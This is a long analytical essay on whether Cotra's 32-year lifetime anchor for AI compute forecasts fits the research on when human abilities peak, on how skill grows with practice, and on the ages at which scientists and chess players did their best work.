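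Vocabulary may be a real example. In the old Wechsler data that Hartshorne and Germine used, it peaked in the late forties, about twenty years earlier than in their online data. They suggested that older people today are better educated and have had more jobs that involve reading. The people who choose to take online tests may also be unusual. Winter and colleagues' adjustment accounts for how much education people had, but it cannot account for what their schools taught.

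A longitudinal study avoids the problem by testing the same people again as they age. But Forsberg and colleagues note that people do better on a test they have taken before, even several years earlier, and that many drop out. Some researchers instead test new samples of people born in the same years. According to Winter and colleagues, those studies show much the same declines as cross-sectional ones, so year of birth probably does not account for the fall in fluid ability.

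Longitudinal studies also find early declines in some abilities. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories*, which pooled data on 14,389 adults from three long-running studies, found that attention, language and executive function (planning and self-control) began to decline in the early thirties, while memory showed no clear decline until after 50. In the Finnish tests, though, memory was among the first abilities to peak. "Memory" covers many tasks, which may peak at different ages.

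### Testing the same Germans twice

*Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) uses longitudinal data on two skills that matter at work: literacy, the ability to understand and use written texts, and numeracy, the ability to use mathematical information in everyday life. An international survey tested 5,379 Germans aged 16 to 65 in 2011 and 2012, and interviewers retested 3,263 of them about three and a half years later.

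The researchers first had to correct for luck. Someone who scores very badly on a test has probably had some bad luck as well as low skill, and will tend to score better next time without having learned anything. Someone who scores very well will tend to do worse. This effect is called reversion to the mean, and it distorts the age curve if people of different ages have different average scores. Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, give the correction as

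corrected change = (second score − first score) + (1 − r) × (first score − average first score)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose r is 0.8 and a person first scores one standard deviation below average. If the person's skill stays the same, the expected second score is 0.8 below average, an apparent gain of 0.2. The correction subtracts 0.2 and leaves no change.

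The researchers then averaged the yearly change at each age and added the changes together, starting from age 16. In the resulting curve, literacy rises until 46 and then falls slightly. Numeracy peaks at 41 and falls more steeply, though never below its level in the early twenties. In a cross-sectional curve from the same survey, German literacy falls from age 20.

#### People who use their skills keep them

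The survey also asked people how often they did tasks like reading letters and emails or calculating prices and budgets. Among the 2,497 who had jobs, Hanushek and colleagues compared those who used each skill more than the median person with those who used it less. The frequent users improved steeply into their fifties and then levelled off, with no average decline by 65. The others began to decline in their mid-thirties.

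The same difference appeared within occupations. After 40, white-collar workers who used their skills often kept improving, while those who used them less stayed about the same. Women's numeracy was a partial exception. It depended less on use, and it declined unless they used it often.

People whose skills are growing for some other reason may choose jobs that involve more reading and arithmetic, so this does not prove that use preserves skill. The researchers measured use at the first test and skill changes afterwards, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, and the association remained after they adjusted for health, exercise and alcohol. But using everything on their list at least monthly, rather than using none of it regularly, was associated with an extra gain of about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. That would add up to a full standard deviation over ten years,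 a gain so large that other differences between the people probably explain part of it.

#### How firm the peak ages are

The study followed each person for only a short part of the span from age 16 to 65. Combining these records into one curve requires assuming that the period in which people grow up affects their level of skill but not how fast it rises or falls. The study also covers only one country and nobody over 65.

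Practice on the test could also affect the estimated peak ages. If everyone scored slightly higher because they had taken the test before, the correction for reversion to the mean would not remove that gain, because the correction averages zero across the whole sample. The fitted curves are so flat near the peak that a shared gain of just 0.01 standard deviations a year would move the peak by roughly six years. The evidence that literacy and numeracy keep rising after 30 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they peak at exactly 46 and 41.

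### A child's brain uses more energy

Nobody has measured how the brain's rate of computation changes with age, but researchers have measured its energy use. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues combined brain scans of people from birth to adulthood and found that the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, peaks in childhood, when it equals 66% of the energy the body uses at rest and 43% of the body's daily energy needs. The peak comes at about age five, according to PsyPost.

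*Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*, a review, reports that the brain's rate of glucose metabolism reaches the adult level by age two and twice that level by three or four. It stays there until about nine and then declines. Growth explains little of this, because the brain is nearly full-sized by then. *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* links the peak to synapse density, which is highest in early childhood, before the brain removes many of its synapses.

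More synapses would also mean more computation by Carlsmith's method. But energy use is only a rough guide to computation, because cells need energy to build and maintain themselves as well as to send signals. Oxygen use, another measure, is only 25% higher in the brains of six-year-olds than in those of young adults.

The effect on the anchor is small in any case. Even on the generous assumption that the brain computes at twice the adult rate from birth to 18, the 32 years would contain as much computation as 50 adult years, an increase of 0.2 orders of magnitude. The timing would change more, with 72% of the total coming before age 18, compared with 56% at a constant rate.

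### Learning grammar after eighteen

People who start a second language as children usually end up speaking it better than people who start as adults, but it is hard to infer from this when the ability to learn declines. If that ability collapsed at 15 and mastering a language took ten years, anyone who started after the age of five would not have enough time to master it. Final proficiency would therefore begin to fall at a starting age of five, even though a ten-year-old could still learn as well as ever.

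Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, in *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018), separated these effects using results from 669,498 people. They made an online grammar quiz that guessed people's native language and dialect, which people shared more than 300,000 times on Facebook. They analysed 95 questions that native speakers answer the same way across dialects. The sample was large enough to fit a model that distinguished current age, age at first exposure to English, and years of experience. In the best fit, the rate of learning grammar stayed constant until age 17.4 and then fell.

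The psychologist Michael Frank objected that they had given no margin of error, had treated every question as equally informative, and might have used a test so easy that good speakers scored about the same. Their model also favoured sudden drops. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, repeated the analysis with more people, scoring that accounted for each question's difficulty, and a model that could fit gradual declines. The drop still began at about 18, with margins of error of about a year either way.

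The results are also uncertain because people aren't randomly assigned an age to start learning English, and those who start early may differ in education or wealth. The model also assumes a fixed amount of grammar to learn. A drop at 18 might not be biological, since that is when many people leave home, start full-time work or specialise at university. Tenenbaum told MIT News that the cause could be either biological or social.

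In the first months of learning a language, adults do better than children, perhaps because they use deliberate strategies and knowledge of their first language. People also keep improving after their rate of learning drops. EL Gazette reports that learners took about 30 years to reach their best grammar. A year of computation at age 25 may therefore improve grammar much less than a year at age 10, although the anchor's formula counts the same amount of computation for both.

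### Why abilities level off or fall

A person's score can stop rising because their brain is ageing, because they practise less, or because they know more and have more to search through. Each cause has different implications for a comparison with AI.

The most familiar explanation for decline is ageing tissue. Hanushek and colleagues cite research showing that the brain loses volume with age and changes in the frontal lobes may make distractions harder to ignore. The steep fall in every WAIS-5 score after 75, including verbal comprehension, fits this explanation well, but some earlier changes don't fit it as well. For example, when Forsberg and colleagues tested 539 people aged 15 to 90, the youngest adults were best at doing two tasks at once, but the loss in performance from combining them did not grow after 35.

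The German results suggest that practice matters too, at least for literacy and numeracy. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* suggests the same. It found that people whose education ended with high school performed best at 17 and people with a bachelor's degree at 22, about the ages at which they would have graduated. If brain maturation alone set the age of peak performance, that age should not depend on when people leave education.

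Michael Ramscar and colleagues argued in *The Myth of Cognitive Decline* (2014) that older people are slower partly because they have more in memory to search. They trained computer models of learning on growing amounts of experience, and the models reproduced patterns that psychologists usually attribute to ageing, although nothing in the models aged. Slower responses therefore need not mean a damaged brain, but the models do not show how much of the slowing in real people comes from having more to search. Forsberg and colleagues found that performance on a task that requires hardly any stored knowledge, judging whether a bar would fit through a gap, fell faster with age than memory did. Having more in memory also does not easily explain why verbal scores fall after 75.

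#### What could happen to an AI model

Ageing tissue has no real counterpart in AI. Developers can copy a model's parameters exactly, and if further training makes the model worse, they can go back to an earlier version.

An AI model does not lose a skill through disuse alone, but further training on new material can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce this by mixing old material in with the new, much as a person keeps up a skill through practice.

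A neural network of a given size does about the same arithmetic for each token no matter how much it has learned, so learning more does not normally slow it down. The closer parallel is a model that looks things up in a collection of documents, because a larger collection contains more near-matches to sort through.

Like people, neural networks can become worse at learning new tasks, in their case after training on a long series of earlier ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Developers also often deliberately make parameter updates smaller towards the end of training. They can start again with a new network, an option that has no equivalent for a person.

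A forecaster can therefore mostly ignore the decline of human abilities with age. The relevant quantity is how much computation a person's brain has done by the time an ability reaches the required level, and that may be well before the ability peaks.

### Which end-ages are defensible

For each ability, the table gives the range of ages the evidence supports and the computation a brain would perform by those ages at Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, before any allowance for efficiency.

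| Ability to match | Defensible end-age | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and reasoning on new problems | 18 to 25 | 6 to 8 × 10²³ |
| Grammar of a first language | 18 for most of it, about 30 for a person's best | 6 to 9 × 10²³ |
| Short-term and working memory | 25 to 35 | 8 × 10²³ to 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Numeracy | about 40 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Literacy | about 45 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Reading other people's emotions | 40 to 50 | 1.3 to 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
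| Vocabulary and general knowledge | 45 to 70 | 1.4 to 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Ability and personality combined | 55 to 60, given Gignac and Zajenkowski's weights | 1.7 to 1.9 × 10²⁴ |

The highest figure is about four times the lowest. On Cotra's assumptions, a factor of four moves the forecast by about 20 months.

Cotra's age of 32 is after the peak for speed and reasoning and before the peak for literacy, numeracy and knowledge. It is a reasonable compromise for a machine that has to do a bit of everything. Her virtual human, however, has to do the work of a remote employee. For that, the mid-forties would be easier to defend if the standard is an average person's best reading and arithmetic, and the early twenties would be easier to defend if a competent young adult is enough. Peak ages for professional skills are harder to give, because a programmer's or an accountant's ability also depends on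 when they started and how much they have practised.

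## How skill grows with practice

Some people learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Before their first lesson, they have spent 17 or 18 years learning to judge distances, follow spoken instructions and notice when a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. The lifetime anchor adds those years and the driving lessons together. Separating them is useful because a company that had trained a generally capable model could add driving, accounting or chess to it one at a time, then copy the result as many times as it liked.

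*Testing the skill-based approach* describes a theory that people learn simple new tasks quickly because they reuse procedures they already know. Someone who has learned to compare two items, for example, can use that procedure in any task that involves comparing. Most computer models of human thinking instead need either long training or a programmer to write the procedures for each task. If the theory is right, the amount of practice a new skill takes depends on how many of its parts the learner already knows. The theory is about simple tasks, and it is much harder to say how many of the parts of surgery or law a newcomer already knows.

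### The power law of practice

People usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described this in 1981 with a formula called the power law of practice, which *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* gives as

Y = a × X^(−b)

Y is the time a task takes, or the error rate, on attempt X. The difficulty of the skill is represented by a, and b represents how fast the learner improves.

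Suppose a clerk takes 100 seconds to check a form for the first time, and b is 0.3. The tenth form takes 50 seconds, the hundredth 25 and the thousandth about 13. Each halving of the time requires ten times as many forms as the one before, and the clerk never stops improving. Asking how much practice a skill takes therefore makes little sense without first choosing a level of performance.

On an exponential curve, each attempt instead closes a fixed share of the gap between the learner's present performance and their best possible one. If the clerk's best possible time is 10 seconds and each form closes 5% of the remaining gap, the hundredth form takes less than 11 seconds. The next 900 forms save about half a second in total.

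Psychologists disagree about which curve describes how an individual's skill improves with practice. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute. The power law became the dominant account, but Heathcote and colleagues argued that it is an artefact of averaging across people whose own curves are exponential. Evans and colleagues later proposed a more flexible formula.

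Averaging could do this because an average can improve more and more slowly even when each learner's rate of improvement stays the same. Suppose two learners start with the same number of errors, and one halves them every 5 attempts and the other every 50. Over the first five attempts their average falls by 28%, mostly because of the quick learner. After 50 attempts the quick learner has almost no errors left, so the average falls at the slow learner's pace, about 7% every five attempts.

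If individual learning is exponential, extra practice eventually brings almost no improvement, and a forecaster could use the hours needed to reach that point as the amount of practice the skill requires. There is no such point if learning follows a power law, so any figure, including 10,000 hours, only measures the practice needed to reach a particular level of skill.

### Where the 10,000 hours came from

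In 1993 Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published a study of violin students at a music academy in Berlin. They asked the students to estimate how much they had practised alone at each age. By 18 the best students had practised for an average of 7,410 hours in total, the good students 5,301 and those training to be music teachers 3,420. By 20 the best had reached about 10,000 hours.

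Ericsson and his colleagues argued that differences in the amount of deliberate practice explained much of the difference between good and outstanding performers. They defined deliberate practice as exercises designed to improve a particular part of one's performance, done with full concentration and with feedback. Playing for fun or performing in concerts did not count.

Malcolm Gladwell's 2008 book *Outliers* popularised the study as the "10,000-hour rule", the claim that anyone who practises a skill for that long will master it. But 10,000 hours was an average, so some of the best students had practised less. These students were also not world-class performers, as the psychologist Brooke Macnamara points out in Scientific American's *Here’s how much practice you need to become the best*.

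#### How much of the difference practice explains

In 2014 Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined the results of 88 studies to estimate what share of the variance in performance between people was associated with differences in practice.

| Field | Share of variance explained by practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sport | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | less than 1% |

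Even the 26% for games, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, leaves most of the difference between players unexplained.

Ericsson replied in 2016 that Macnamara and her colleagues had mixed deliberate practice with less effective kinds, and that yearly estimates of practice would be better than lifetime totals. They answered in *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016) that practice explained a sizeable 18% of performance in sport but left much more unexplained. They reported that the share was 22% in studies that measured only individual practice. They also noted that Ericsson's own main conclusions were based on lifetime totals.

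A large study of online chess players supports Ericsson on one point, that some kinds of practice are much better than others. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* followed 44,213 players on Chess.com, using the site's records rather than the players' memories. The players spent more than 90% of their time on games. Activities closer to deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement per hour. But the players chose their own activities, and those who studied may have been more motivated to improve. An extra hour of study may also help most when a player has done very little.

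#### What a share of variance leaves out

A forecaster needs to know how much practice it takes to reach a certain level, which the share of variance explained by practice doesn't measure. If every surgeon had trained for 10,000 hours, training would explain none of the differences in skill between them, even though nobody could operate without it. The figure for professions may be tiny partly for this reason and partly because it is hard to measure how well people do their jobs.

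In a survey of chess players in Argentina by Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet, every player who had become a master had practised for at least 3,000 hours, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice*. But practice did not guarantee the title. Campitelli, himself a player and coach, said that many people had reached much higher levels than he had with much less practice. So 3,000 hours looks more like a minimum for a chess master than a typical amount.

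### Do people learn at the same rate?

If some people need several times as much practice as others, the number of hours a skill takes depends on who is learning it. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues examined how much students differ. They used 27 datasets from educational software, with about 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students of mathematics, science, languages and computer science. The datasets divided each subject into small skills and recorded every attempt.

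Their model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance has log-odds of 1.39. Leaving out the adjustments for how hard each skill is, the model is

log-odds of a right answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

A typical student got about 65% right on the first attempt and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. Starting level made a large difference. A student at the 25th percentile for starting level needed about 13 attempts, and one at the 75th percentile needed about four. Learning rate made little difference. A student at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed about eight attempts, and one at the 75th needed about seven.

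#### Who counts as having started ahead

*Critique of Paper* gives an example of what "the same learning rate" means in the model. One student starts at 55% and reaches 80% after 13 attempts, a gain of 0.09 in log-odds per attempt. Another starts at about 75% and reaches 80% in three or four attempts, a gain of 0.08 per attempt. They learn at about the same rate, although the first needs almost four times as much practice to reach 80%.

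The critique's main objection is that the students had already received some teaching before the first recorded attempt. If a student learned more than others from that lesson, the gain appears in the model as a head start, though it may be a sign of faster learning. This is a serious problem for the claim that people learn at similar rates, because quick learners might gain most from the first lesson.

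*Learning Rate Differences Exist*, by the same critic, goes further and says that Koedinger's data show a twofold difference in learning rate between the 25th and 75th percentiles. That is hard to reconcile with the figures Lee and colleagues report. They found a typical learning rate of 0.09 per attempt and a gap of 0.018 between the two percentiles, so a student at the 75th percentile learns only about 1.2 times as fast as one at the 25th.

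#### A result that depends on which attempts count

The gap in learning rates may be larger than it looks. Lee and colleagues refitted the same model to 20 of the datasets, using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The spread in starting levels hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates increased in 18 datasets, with a median increase of 118%. The average learning rate also rose. Increasing the spread in their typical figures by that much would make a student at the 75th percentile learn about one and a half times as fast as one at the 25th.

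One possible reason is that the model fits a straight line to a curve that flattens out. Someone with five attempts at a skill is measured on the steep part of the curve, and someone with 100 attempts mostly on the flat part. Another possible reason is that much educational software moves students on once they have mastered a skill, so quick learners leave short records. In one college course, 16% of the records contained 80% of the attempts, and these long records largely determined the result. Lee and colleagues did not try to determine which explanation matters most.

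Other researchers have found the same regularity in new data. In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali of Carnegie Learning found it among more than 15,000 students who used the company's mathematics tutor. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analysed more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students who were weaker in mathematics started out knowing less about the topics that use a lot of mathematics, but they learned those topics almost as fast as everyone else. Both studies used records of ordinary coursework, in which students practise different amounts, so both may have the problem that Lee and colleagues found.

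The large differences in starting level are therefore better established than the small differences in learning rate. The differences in starting level fit the idea that people need little practice to learn a new skill when they already know most of what it requires. But all these studies measured small skills that students practise for minutes or hours, and it is uncertain whether the results apply to expertise that takes years.

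### Child stars and world-class adults

Most research on practice has studied students, young performers and adults below the highest level. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth, Hambrick and Macnamara, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, famous composers and the world's best chess players.

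The review first examines whether outstanding children become outstanding adults. Among athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as adults, and 72% of those who competed internationally as adults had not done so as juniors. Only about 13% of all athletes who reached international level at either age did so at both, which is why the review describes the two groups as "nearly 90%" different people. The figure is similar in chess when the world's top ten players under 14 are compared with the top ten adults.

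Early success still strongly predicts adult success. Fewer than 1% of young athletes reach an international junior championship, and their odds of reaching a senior one are 49 times those of the other young athletes. Most adult champions come from the other 99% only because that group is so much larger.

More surprisingly, the very best adults had practised more widely and progressed more slowly at first than those just below them. World-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less and improved more slowly when young. On average, they had also spent nine years practising two other sports. Nobel laureates had studied or worked in more fields than winners of national science prizes, and early in their careers they received fewer citations than nominees who never won. Across fields, the differences in breadth and early progress were mostly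 around half a standard deviation.

The chess evidence is much thinner, comparing 15 players who reached the world's top three with nine who peaked between fourth and tenth. The top-three players averaged 62 fewer rating points than the others at age 14, but 48 more at their best.

Güllich and colleagues suggest that people who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them, or that varied experience makes them better at learning. Children who specialise later may also avoid burnout and injury. In *Purdue psychological sciences researcher explores factors behind peak — and poor — performance*, Macnamara told Hoffa that she would like to know whether an autonomous system would also benefit from learning several related skills.

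#### The problem with studying only the best

Critics objected that the negative relationship could come from how the people studied were selected. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who argued that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the correlation. Statisticians call this collider bias, or Berkson's paradox.

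For example, suppose people score 1, 2 or 3 for early performance and 1, 2 or 3 for adult performance, and every combination is equally common, so the two scores are unrelated. In a study that includes only people whose scores add up to at least 5, early success would look like a disadvantage, because those with an early score of 2 all have an adult score of 3, while those with an early score of 3 average 2.5 as adults.

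In this example, early performance directly helps people get into the sample. That could happen in science, where an early reputation may help someone win a nomination. If only adult performance decides who gets in, selection usually weakens a positive relationship, but it can sometimes reverse one. A person who practised little may need extraordinary talent to reach the elite, and that talent may then make them one of its best performers.

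*Studying the Best Can Mislead* used simulations and long-term records of chess players and athletes to test how selection changes the apparent effect of early advantages. Selection alone could weaken or reverse that apparent effect, and the result depended heavily on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

Güllich and colleagues discuss two other statistical explanations: that performance varies little among the very best, and reversion to the mean. They reject both because neither would explain a negative relationship. Collider bias can explain one, but they do not address it. The comparison therefore cannot show that broad early practice helps, though such practice may still be useful.

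The dispute makes little difference to a forecaster who needs only a rough estimate of how much practice expertise takes, because national-class athletes and national prize-winners are already experts by ordinary standards. But if Güllich and colleagues are right, reaching the very highest level also takes practice in other fields, so hours in the main field will understate the total.

### The cost of practice in FLOP

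Multiplying seconds of practice by Carlsmith's brain speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives the computation that a learner's brain performs while practising.

| Activity | Hours | Seconds | Computation (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to drive | 20 | 7.2 × 10⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.007% |
| Least practice among the Argentine chess masters | 3,000 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10²² | 1.1% |
| Average for the best Berlin violinists by age 20 | 10,000 | 3.6 × 10⁷ | 3.6 × 10²² | 3.6% |
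| Living to 32 | 280,000 | 10⁹ | 10²⁴ | 100% |

At 2020 prices, 3.6 × 10²² FLOP would have cost about $360,000, and the driving practice about $700. Cotra's efficiency allowance multiplies these costs by 1,000, to about $360 million and $700,000. It multiplies the cost of the whole lifetime by the same factor, so their shares of that cost stay the same.

On these figures, it is reasonable to expect expertise to follow soon after general ability. On Cotra's assumptions, the gap between cost and budget halves about every ten months, so adding 10,000 hours of practice to the lifetime total delays the forecast date by only about two weeks. Adding ten such skills delays it by between four and five months. A person has time to reach that level in only a few skills, but a developer can train a model once in each skill and then copy it.

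#### Why the figures may mislead

The violinists' 10,000 hours were part of their first 20 years, so the lifetime total already includes them. The brain also keeps working between practice sessions, and sleep helps people retain what they have practised. If someone spreads 20 hours of driving over three months, their brain performs about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, roughly a hundred times the figure in the table. Nobody knows how much of that computation contributes to learning to drive.

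The low compute estimate for driving also depends on the learner having already grown up. Self-driving systems, which start without a person's general knowledge of the world, have needed far more than 20 hours of driving data. The 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is therefore at best an estimate of the extra compute needed to learn driving for a machine that already has something like an 18-year-old's general ability. There is also no good reason to expect the same efficiency allowance for one extra skill as for the whole of growing up. A model might be nearly as good as a person at building on what it knows but much worse at acquiring that knowledge, or the reverse.

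The chess players' results suggest that hours are also a poor measure of practice. If an hour of deliberate practice can improve a player as much as three or four hours of games, two people can reach the same level after very different amounts of computation. The skill level matters too, because improvement slows with practice. The clerk needed ten times as many forms to get from 25 seconds to 13 as to get from 50 to 25.

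Finally, learning may be limited by feedback rather than computation, which is the problem behind Cotra's effective horizon length. A computer can play chess against itself far faster than people can, but a surgeon may have to wait months to find out whether an operation worked. Without a good simulation, an AI system learning such a job would also have to wait for the results, however much computation it had.

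## The ages at which people do their best work

Tests of memory and vocabulary only indirectly measure the kind of work Karnofsky took as his standard, such as contributing to a science. A forecaster can also look at the ages at which people made discoveries, founded companies or played their best chess. Leading scientists and inventors of the twentieth century made their discoveries and inventions at an average age of about 39, somewhat above the 32 years in Cotra's calculation, and the average rose over the century.

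### Nobel laureates and great inventors

*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) found that 544 Nobel laureates did their prize-winning research at an average age of 38.6, and that 286 inventors listed in two almanacs of technology made their inventions at an average age of 39.0. Across both groups, 42% did this work in their thirties, 30% in their forties and 14% after 50. Only 7% had done it by 26, the age at which Albert Einstein and Paul Dirac made major contributions to physics.

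The average age rose by five or six years over the century, or by about eight once Jones adjusted for field and country of birth. Part of that rise has nothing to do with learning. A country with more 50-year-olds will get more of its inventions from 50-year-olds, even if nobody's abilities change. Jones separated the two effects with a formula:

share of great work done at age a = (number of people aged a × their average potential) ÷ (the same product summed over all ages)

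He estimated the potential using the number of Americans of each age from the census and the shares from the innovators' ages. He found that the average age at which American innovators began productive research rose from about 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000. The age of greatest potential rose from about 30 to nearly 40. Potential in later life hardly changed, so people did not make up for starting late. The estimate of an eight-year delay uses only 294 people and has a margin of error of about six years either way, so the evidence that innovators started later is much stronger than the evidence that the delay was exactly eight years.

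Longer training probably explains much of the delay. Nobel laureates' age at their highest degree, nearly always a doctorate, rose by about four years over the century. Jones also found that future laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when a world war broke out finished their doctorates about two years later than others. The 66 who were between degrees in 1939 also did their prize-winning work two to three years later. The First World War had little effect on the age of achievement, but only ten people were between degrees in 1914.

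The scientists whose training was interrupted by war seem to have had to make up the learning they missed before doing their great work. If readiness for such work depended only on the brain reaching a certain age, the interruption should not have delayed it. But some of the delay may have come from not having a doctorate, which scientists usually need to get a research post.

### The burden of knowledge

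Jones's explanation is that researchers must first learn the results their work builds on, so each discovery adds to what the next generation has to learn. Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, called this the knowledge burden. Researchers can respond by training for longer, or by specialising and relying on colleagues for what they haven't learned.

In its simplest form, the argument is

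training time = breadth of expertise × distance to the frontier

where the frontier is the edge of what is known. Suppose researchers train for 20% longer than their predecessors and still end up with expertise that is 20% narrower. The distance must then have grown by half, because 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5.

Nobody can measure that distance directly, so Jones looked for changes in the other two quantities. In American patents from 1975 to 2000, the age at which inventors received their first patent rose at a rate of six years a century. The number of inventors per patent grew by more than 10% a decade, and inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents. Longer lives or less efficient teaching could also explain longer training, but it is harder to see why they would make people specialise.

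#### When physicists got younger

New knowledge can also make old knowledge less necessary. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) studied 525 Nobel laureates and compared the average age at which laureates did their prize-winning work near the beginning of the twentieth century with the average near its end.

| Field | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 |
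|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

Changes over time within each field explained 12.3% of the variance in age, while differences between the fields explained only 2.5%. Together they left most of the variance unexplained, and the averages for the late period are uncertain by five or six years either way.

In physics, the share of prize-winning work done by people aged 30 or under rose to a peak of 31% in 1923. The share done by age 40 peaked at 78% in 1934 and had fallen to 19% by 2000. These peaks coincided with the development of quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at very small scales, which replaced much of the older theory. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew little classical electromagnetism, but at 23 he produced the first consistent version of quantum mechanics.

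Two other patterns fit the idea that the required learning depends on the work. Theorists were about 4.4 years younger than experimenters and other empirical scientists when they did their prize-winning work. Highly cited physics papers from the 1930s referred to unusually recent work, as one would expect if researchers could skip more of the older literature. Jones and Weinberg did not establish what caused these changes. *Creative Careers*, a study of Nobel laureates in economics, is harder to reconcile with a simple account based on training because it estimates that many important economists reached their creative peak well before 30.

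#### Grants and jobs

Institutions also affect when people can do their best work. According to *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* (2008), the average age at which researchers with PhDs received their first grant as lead investigator from the US National Institutes of Health rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. That is several times faster than the rise in training time that Jones found. Biology may have become harder to learn over that period, but competition for money and jobs probably accounts for a good part of the increase.

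Jones considered a related explanation, that research has become more expensive and scientists now spend longer building the reputation they need to get funding. He replied that prize-winning economists had also become older, although they rarely need large grants. This is a reasonable argument that funding isn't the whole explanation, but funding could still matter in laboratory sciences.

### Why the peak may reflect how much people publish

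A scientist may do their best work at 38 rather than 55 just because they publish more at 38, not because they are better at research then. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), using 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations over ten years, then looked at where each physicist's most cited paper came in the sequence of their publications.

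In a study of physicists, a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of papers they published. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but this was because they published more papers in those years. Someone who writes 40 papers in their thirties and ten in their sixties is four times as likely to write their best one in their thirties, even though every paper has the same chance of being the best.

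To check, the researchers kept the dates of each physicist's papers and shuffled the citation counts among them. The most cited papers fell at the same points in people's careers as before. The pattern also held in six other disciplines.

Scientists still differed greatly from one another. The researchers modelled the impact of a paper as

citations after ten years = Q × p

where p is the potential of the project, which depends on luck, and Q is the scientist's ability to make something of it. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before the best of them can be expected to get 30 citations. With a Q of 10, the best of the same number of papers should get about 250. Q also hardly changed with experience. For 95% of the physicists with at least 50 papers, the difference between the first and second halves of their output was no larger than chance would produce.

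If Q is already at its long-term level when scientists begin to publish, they have by then learned most of what makes their papers influential. This suggests ending the lifetime anchor's learning period at the start of a research career, which Jones put at about age 31 in 2000, rather than at the career's peak near 40. Cotra's 32 years would then be about right. The finding is compatible with the burden of knowledge, which concerns how long people train before their careers begin.

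But a stable Q does not prove that scientists stop learning. Growing experience could offset a decline in their own abilities, and so could better collaborators, since senior researchers often publish with students and younger colleagues. The researchers got similar results after dividing credit among co-authors, but citation records can't show who had the important idea. Other studies disagree about whether older scientists' papers have less impact, according to the evidence review in *Generational differences in international research collaboration* (2021).

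### Chess players improve earlier, while founders succeed later

A computer can evaluate chess moves directly, without relying on citations, which depend on reputation and fashion. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compares 1.6 million moves from more than 24,000 professional games with the best move a chess program found in each position. The games were played between 1890 and 2014 by world champions and their opponents.

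Scimex's *Chess players ‘peak’ in their mid-thirties* reports that chess players improved sharply until their early twenties, peaked at about 35 and declined slightly after 45. Sunde explained in LMU's *Better than our predecessors* (2020) that players who are no longer good enough leave professional tournaments, which is likely to affect the results from about age 50. The true decline is therefore probably steeper than the results show.

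Over the 125 years, the age curve shifted towards younger ages, the opposite of what happened in science. The biggest improvement was among players under 20, and performance rose fastest in the 1990s, when chess programs for home computers became common. According to Medical Xpress (2020), players have also become more experienced, since professionals play far more matches than they did a century ago. World Chess claims that a 14-year-old can now learn what a player in the 1970s would not have learned until 25.

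Chess knowledge accumulates too, so growing knowledge does not always mean a later peak. Better teaching and faster feedback can outweigh the effect of having more to learn. A chess program can show a player a mistake immediately, while a scientist may need years to learn that an idea was wrong. Chess also has fixed rules and the same goal in every game, whereas a scientist has to find a problem that nobody has solved.

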